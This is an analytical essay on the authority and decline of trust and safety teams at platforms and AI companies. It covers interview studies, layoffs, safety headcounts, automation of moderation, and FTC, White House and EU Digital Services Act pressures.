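Weigl and Bodó (2025), in *Trust and Safety*, interviewed 19 people, from moderators to executives, some of whom worked outside platforms, and found that trust and safety staff have a lot of responsibility but not much authority. They asked whether these teams could connect a platform's commercial aims with the public interest. They used the sociological idea of "facework", in which people come to trust an institution through the individuals who represent it, as a nervous passenger might trust an airline because the crew seem calm. They found that this hardly happens in trust and safety, because the staff lack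 the visibility, resources and authority for it. For example, a user who loses an account may only ever see a standard message.

Shulruff and Menking were more interested in what the work is like. They let their 47 interviewees talk about their careers, labelled passages of the transcripts with the interviewees' own phrases, and grouped the labels into themes. Many interviewees said colleagues saw them as a cost, or as "blockers" who say no to new products. These interviewees felt responsible for preventing serious harm but had limited power to do so. Staff outside the United States had even less power, because leadership positions often remained in the US. One interviewee said working hours in India and the US overlapped by only three or four hours a day, even when they worked late.

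Trust and safety staff usually had to convince another department to build anything they needed. In the mid-2010s, one interviewee's team removed ISIS execution videos, which other users downloaded and reposted. The team told the engineers to build a tool that would find every copy. The interviewee thought a thousand more reviewers would never have caught them all.

Although Shulruff and Menking didn't ask about trauma, interviewees described being constantly on alert, feeling isolated and shutting down emotionally. Some felt unable to take the time off their companies offered, because other people would see whatever they left unreviewed. Shulruff and Menking nevertheless argue that emotion is an asset in this work. An investigator needs empathy to understand why a message frightened someone, and enough detachment to hear the other person's account. When managers worried that the material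 would be too distressing for people with a history of mental illness, one interviewee objected that personal experience had made it easier to handle.

All but two of the 47 participants still worked in trust and safety or a related job in the technology industry. People who had left in frustration are therefore mostly missing from the sample, and they might have given a bleaker account.

None of this is strong evidence about AI companies. Shulruff and Menking do not identify any participants from AI developers, and they finished interviewing in the summer of 2024, too early to capture how generative AI was changing the field. The clearest evidence comes from *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), for which Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 people from gaming companies, marketplaces and AI platforms about the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary, these people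 also struggled with heavy responsibility and dependence on other teams. Tech Policy Press quotes one who suspected that companies were testing how little moderation they could get away with around elections. But the sample was small, and only some of the interviewees came from AI platforms.

### The cuts since 2022

Elon Musk dismissed 80 per cent of Twitter's staff after buying the company in 2022, and Meta, Amazon and Alphabet then made deep cuts to their trust and safety teams, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The 80 per cent figure covers the whole company, not trust and safety alone. Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink ‘trust and safety’ teams* (2023) reported that social media companies had cut hundreds of content moderation jobs by February of that year.

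The hundreds of jobs lost are a small share of the profession, which employs more than 100,000 people worldwide, according to a Trust & Safety Professional Association estimate cited in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025). Meta alone reports 40,000 in safety and security combined. The losses could still greatly reduce the staff's influence, depending on who left. Knittel and Menking write in *Bridging Theory & Practice* that platforms also slashed their budgets for internal research. Without research, staff find it harder to show managers that a feature is hurting people. An essay on moral injury in Tech Policy Press says that employees who lose their jobs may expect the company to weaken or drop their work, because nobody is left inside to argue for it.

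Governments have added to the pressure. According to the same essay, the Trump administration barred highly skilled foreign workers from one type of American visa if they had been involved in what it called censorship of protected speech. Removing a post could therefore affect a foreign moderator's right to stay in the United States.

### Silence at TrustCon

In 2025 Meta rewrote its speech rules to permit some attacks on women, immigrants and transgender people. The journalist Casey Newton waited more than six months for a trust and safety leader to resign in protest or criticise the changes on the record, but none did. That July, Newton went to the TrustCon conference hoping to hear someone object. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes panels there on age verification and on apps that make fake nude pictures of people. Charlotte Willner, who runs the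 field's professional association, spoke in general terms about institutions proving fragile. She told Newton that the whole point of the industry was that nobody was supposed to see the people in it.

Casey Newton described trust and safety workers' public silence as close to surrender. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) reports replies from readers who disagreed. They said that workers who speak out may lose their jobs and be unable to find others, since the large platforms had all moved in the same direction. They also pointed to the harassment of Yoel Roth, who had resigned as Twitter's head of trust and safety. Several thought public criticism would achieve nothing. Chris Roberts, a leader in the field, argued that the work succeeds only behind the scenes, through guidance, difficult cases and advocacy inside the company.

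Roberts may be right, but outsiders can't easily check, because quiet influence looks the same to them as none. Meta's new rules are evidence against the claim, at least for that company, because staff didn't prevent the changes Newton wrote about, though they may have prevented something worse. The silence also reduces the profession's bargaining power, because overruling the team is less risky if managers know that nobody will resign publicly.

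### How many people work on safety at AI companies?

In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate that the people working on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, 2026). Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*.

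The combined figure hides large differences between companies. Mentat gives reported figures of about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those are right, the other two companies had about 170 between them. The summary also doesn't define a safety job, which is a bigger problem because the count could include alignment researchers, abuse investigators and policy writers, or only some of them. Counting Google DeepMind alone would also leave out Google's central Trust and Safety department.

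The number of safety staff varies greatly with the definition. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 full-time staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind in its table of technical safety organisations. Olson's figure for OpenAI is about 13 times as high, though the two counts come from different years. Neither figure covers trust and safety staff, so nobody outside the companies can say whether trust and safety teams are growing or shrinking.

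Job advertisements are another indication of priorities. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose in a year from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. This doesn't mean that the companies hired fewer safety staff. If a company goes from 5 safety openings out of 100 to 10 out of 300, the number of safety openings has doubled even though their share has fallen.

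Headcount is an imperfect guide to influence. Three people who must approve every release could have more influence than 300 who answer user reports. But a team too small to read the evidence will have trouble winning an argument about it.

### What AI does to the job

AI models are also taking over some of the work. Kelley and colleagues held their workshops with trust and safety experts from industry, civil society and universities between March 2024 and January 2025, at Google offices in Asia, Europe and North America. The researchers withheld most details about the participants to protect their identities, so readers can't tell whether any worked at an AI developer.

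Participants expected software to take over the obvious cases, including those in languages for which companies have few reviewers. Kelley and colleagues add that software could also group together abuse photographs of the same child, search forums for coordinated falsehoods and help trace the accounts and payments behind a scam. Models have improved a lot since the workshops, so software can probably now do some tasks that participants thought needed a person.

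Other parts of the job are growing. People still have to judge ambiguous posts and collect difficult examples to test whether a model can do the work, and more automated decisions will mean more appeals. One child safety expert said that reports sometimes increased by a couple of hundred per cent in a year while resources stayed flat. Automation can spare reviewers some of the worst images, but testing a model exposes staff to harmful material in a new way. Another expert described having to think like an abuser to write the request, then look at what the model produced.

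An expert on hate speech worried that executives could easily dismiss human reviewers once software cheaply removes the blatant abuse. The reviewers cost more than the software and are left with ambiguous cases, such as a poem that may contain a coded slur. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company receives 10,000 reports a day, of which 9,500 are easy and take one minute each, and 500 are hard and take 20 minutes each. The easy reports need about 20 full-time reviewers and the hard ones about 21. Software that handles every easy report would automate 95 per cent of the reports but slightly less than half of the work. An executive who then cuts 95 per cent of the reviewers would leave most of the hard reports unread.

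Easy cases also teach people the job. One moderator in the study had once wanted software to handle 95 per cent of the work but came to value the simple decisions, partly because banning an obvious offender is satisfying. Teams also use these decisions to learn where their limits are and to argue about them. A new reviewer who starts with hard cases like the coded poem doesn't get that practice.

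This loss may affect AI companies later than the platforms, because AI companies have been hiring people the platforms trained. OpenAI's operations team, for example, asks applicants for at least five years' experience. If platforms cut and automate their junior jobs, fewer people will gain that experience.

Automation could also weaken the staff's position in arguments about products. OpenAI discovered the medical spam by accident. Software that sorts conversations into known categories can miss a new kind of abuse, and reviewers who no longer read ordinary cases are less likely to notice it and tell the people who design the product.

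### Pressure from Washington and Brussels

Three government actions in the second half of 2026 could strengthen these teams. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models.

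The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a company's own promises matter. If a company tells parents it will alert them when a child is in crisis, and the alerts don't arrive, the agency could ask whether the promise was deceptive. A trust and safety manager who wants engineers to fix the alerts then has a legal argument as well as a moral one. But the company's lawyers might prefer a cheaper solution, such as promising less or discouraging staff from putting their worries in writing.

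The second action is a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. The promise to form safety teams may change little at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already have several teams that could be called that. If the standards cover only dangerous abilities in models, the staff who deal with fraud and harassment may gain nothing from either promise.

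On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a law written mainly for platforms and search engines. The designation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, users' mental and physical well-being, elections and public security, among other things, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

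Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI will also face independent audits and will have to give approved researchers data for studying these risks. Outsiders could check some of what the company's teams report about their own work. But the designation concerns search, and much of what people do with ChatGPT doesn't involve search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the law may still cover ordinary conversations, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and the chat function arguably is one. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT may never trigger a web search, and if the law doesn't cover that conversation, trust and safety staff who worry about it will again have to rely on persuasion.

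### Does compliance give staff authority or replace their judgment?

Newton blames the Digital Services Act for part of the profession's decline. Newton thinks the law helped turn an idealistic effort to protect human rights into a checklist for lawyers. In Newton's view, trust and safety may come to resemble human resources, a department that claims to serve people but mainly protects the company. Matheus Bevilacqua, who worked on trust and safety at Uber and Zoom, told Newton that companies now ask how little they can do without being fined. Techdirt reports that TrustCon attendees kept bringing up an article in which Daphne Keller argues that regulators are turning the field into a compliance function.

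Two studies offer some support for this beyond complaints at a conference. The hate and harassment experts in Kelley and colleagues' study felt that platforms often put compliance work ahead of work on hate and harassment, where the law is less clear. Some of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said regulation and automation were reducing their freedom to find creative solutions. A law that lists certain harms can make it harder to get funding for work on other harms.

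The best defence of the law came from an employee of a large platform, who told Newton that it sets a minimum and doesn't stop a company from doing more. The employee said that idealism alone had failed, whereas a legal duty at least gets something done. Other workers said that new laws had finally forced their companies to take child safety seriously. Citron and Waldman give a reason to doubt that the voluntary system was ever very strong. For decades, American companies cited their moderation and safety features to resist laws that would have made them accountable for abuse by users, which was part of the teams' value to their employers.

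Both sides describe real effects, and the Tumbler Ridge case shows how they can arise together. An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance in June 2025 would have found a written test for calling the police, trained reviewers and a decision that followed the test, so the company would have passed. The problem was the test itself, and the employees who wanted to call the police anyway were using judgment that a checklist would not have captured. But if the auditor had also been entitled to see staff objections and ask managers why they had rejected them, the same audit could have given those employees more influence.

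Rules about process would therefore help staff more than a longer list of harms. A rule could require a company to record a team's objections before a launch and name any executive who overruled them. Staff who know the cases would still make the judgments, and managers would find it more awkward to ignore them.

Staff would also need protection, because auditors can read only the objections that somebody dared to write down. Citron and Waldman propose an independent union of privacy professionals that would help people entering the industry negotiate job security. Jackson, in a commentary for Tech Policy Press, finds this the most exciting part of their article. A similar union for trust and safety staff would be hard to organise while companies are cutting jobs, but it would address the fear that Newton's readers described.
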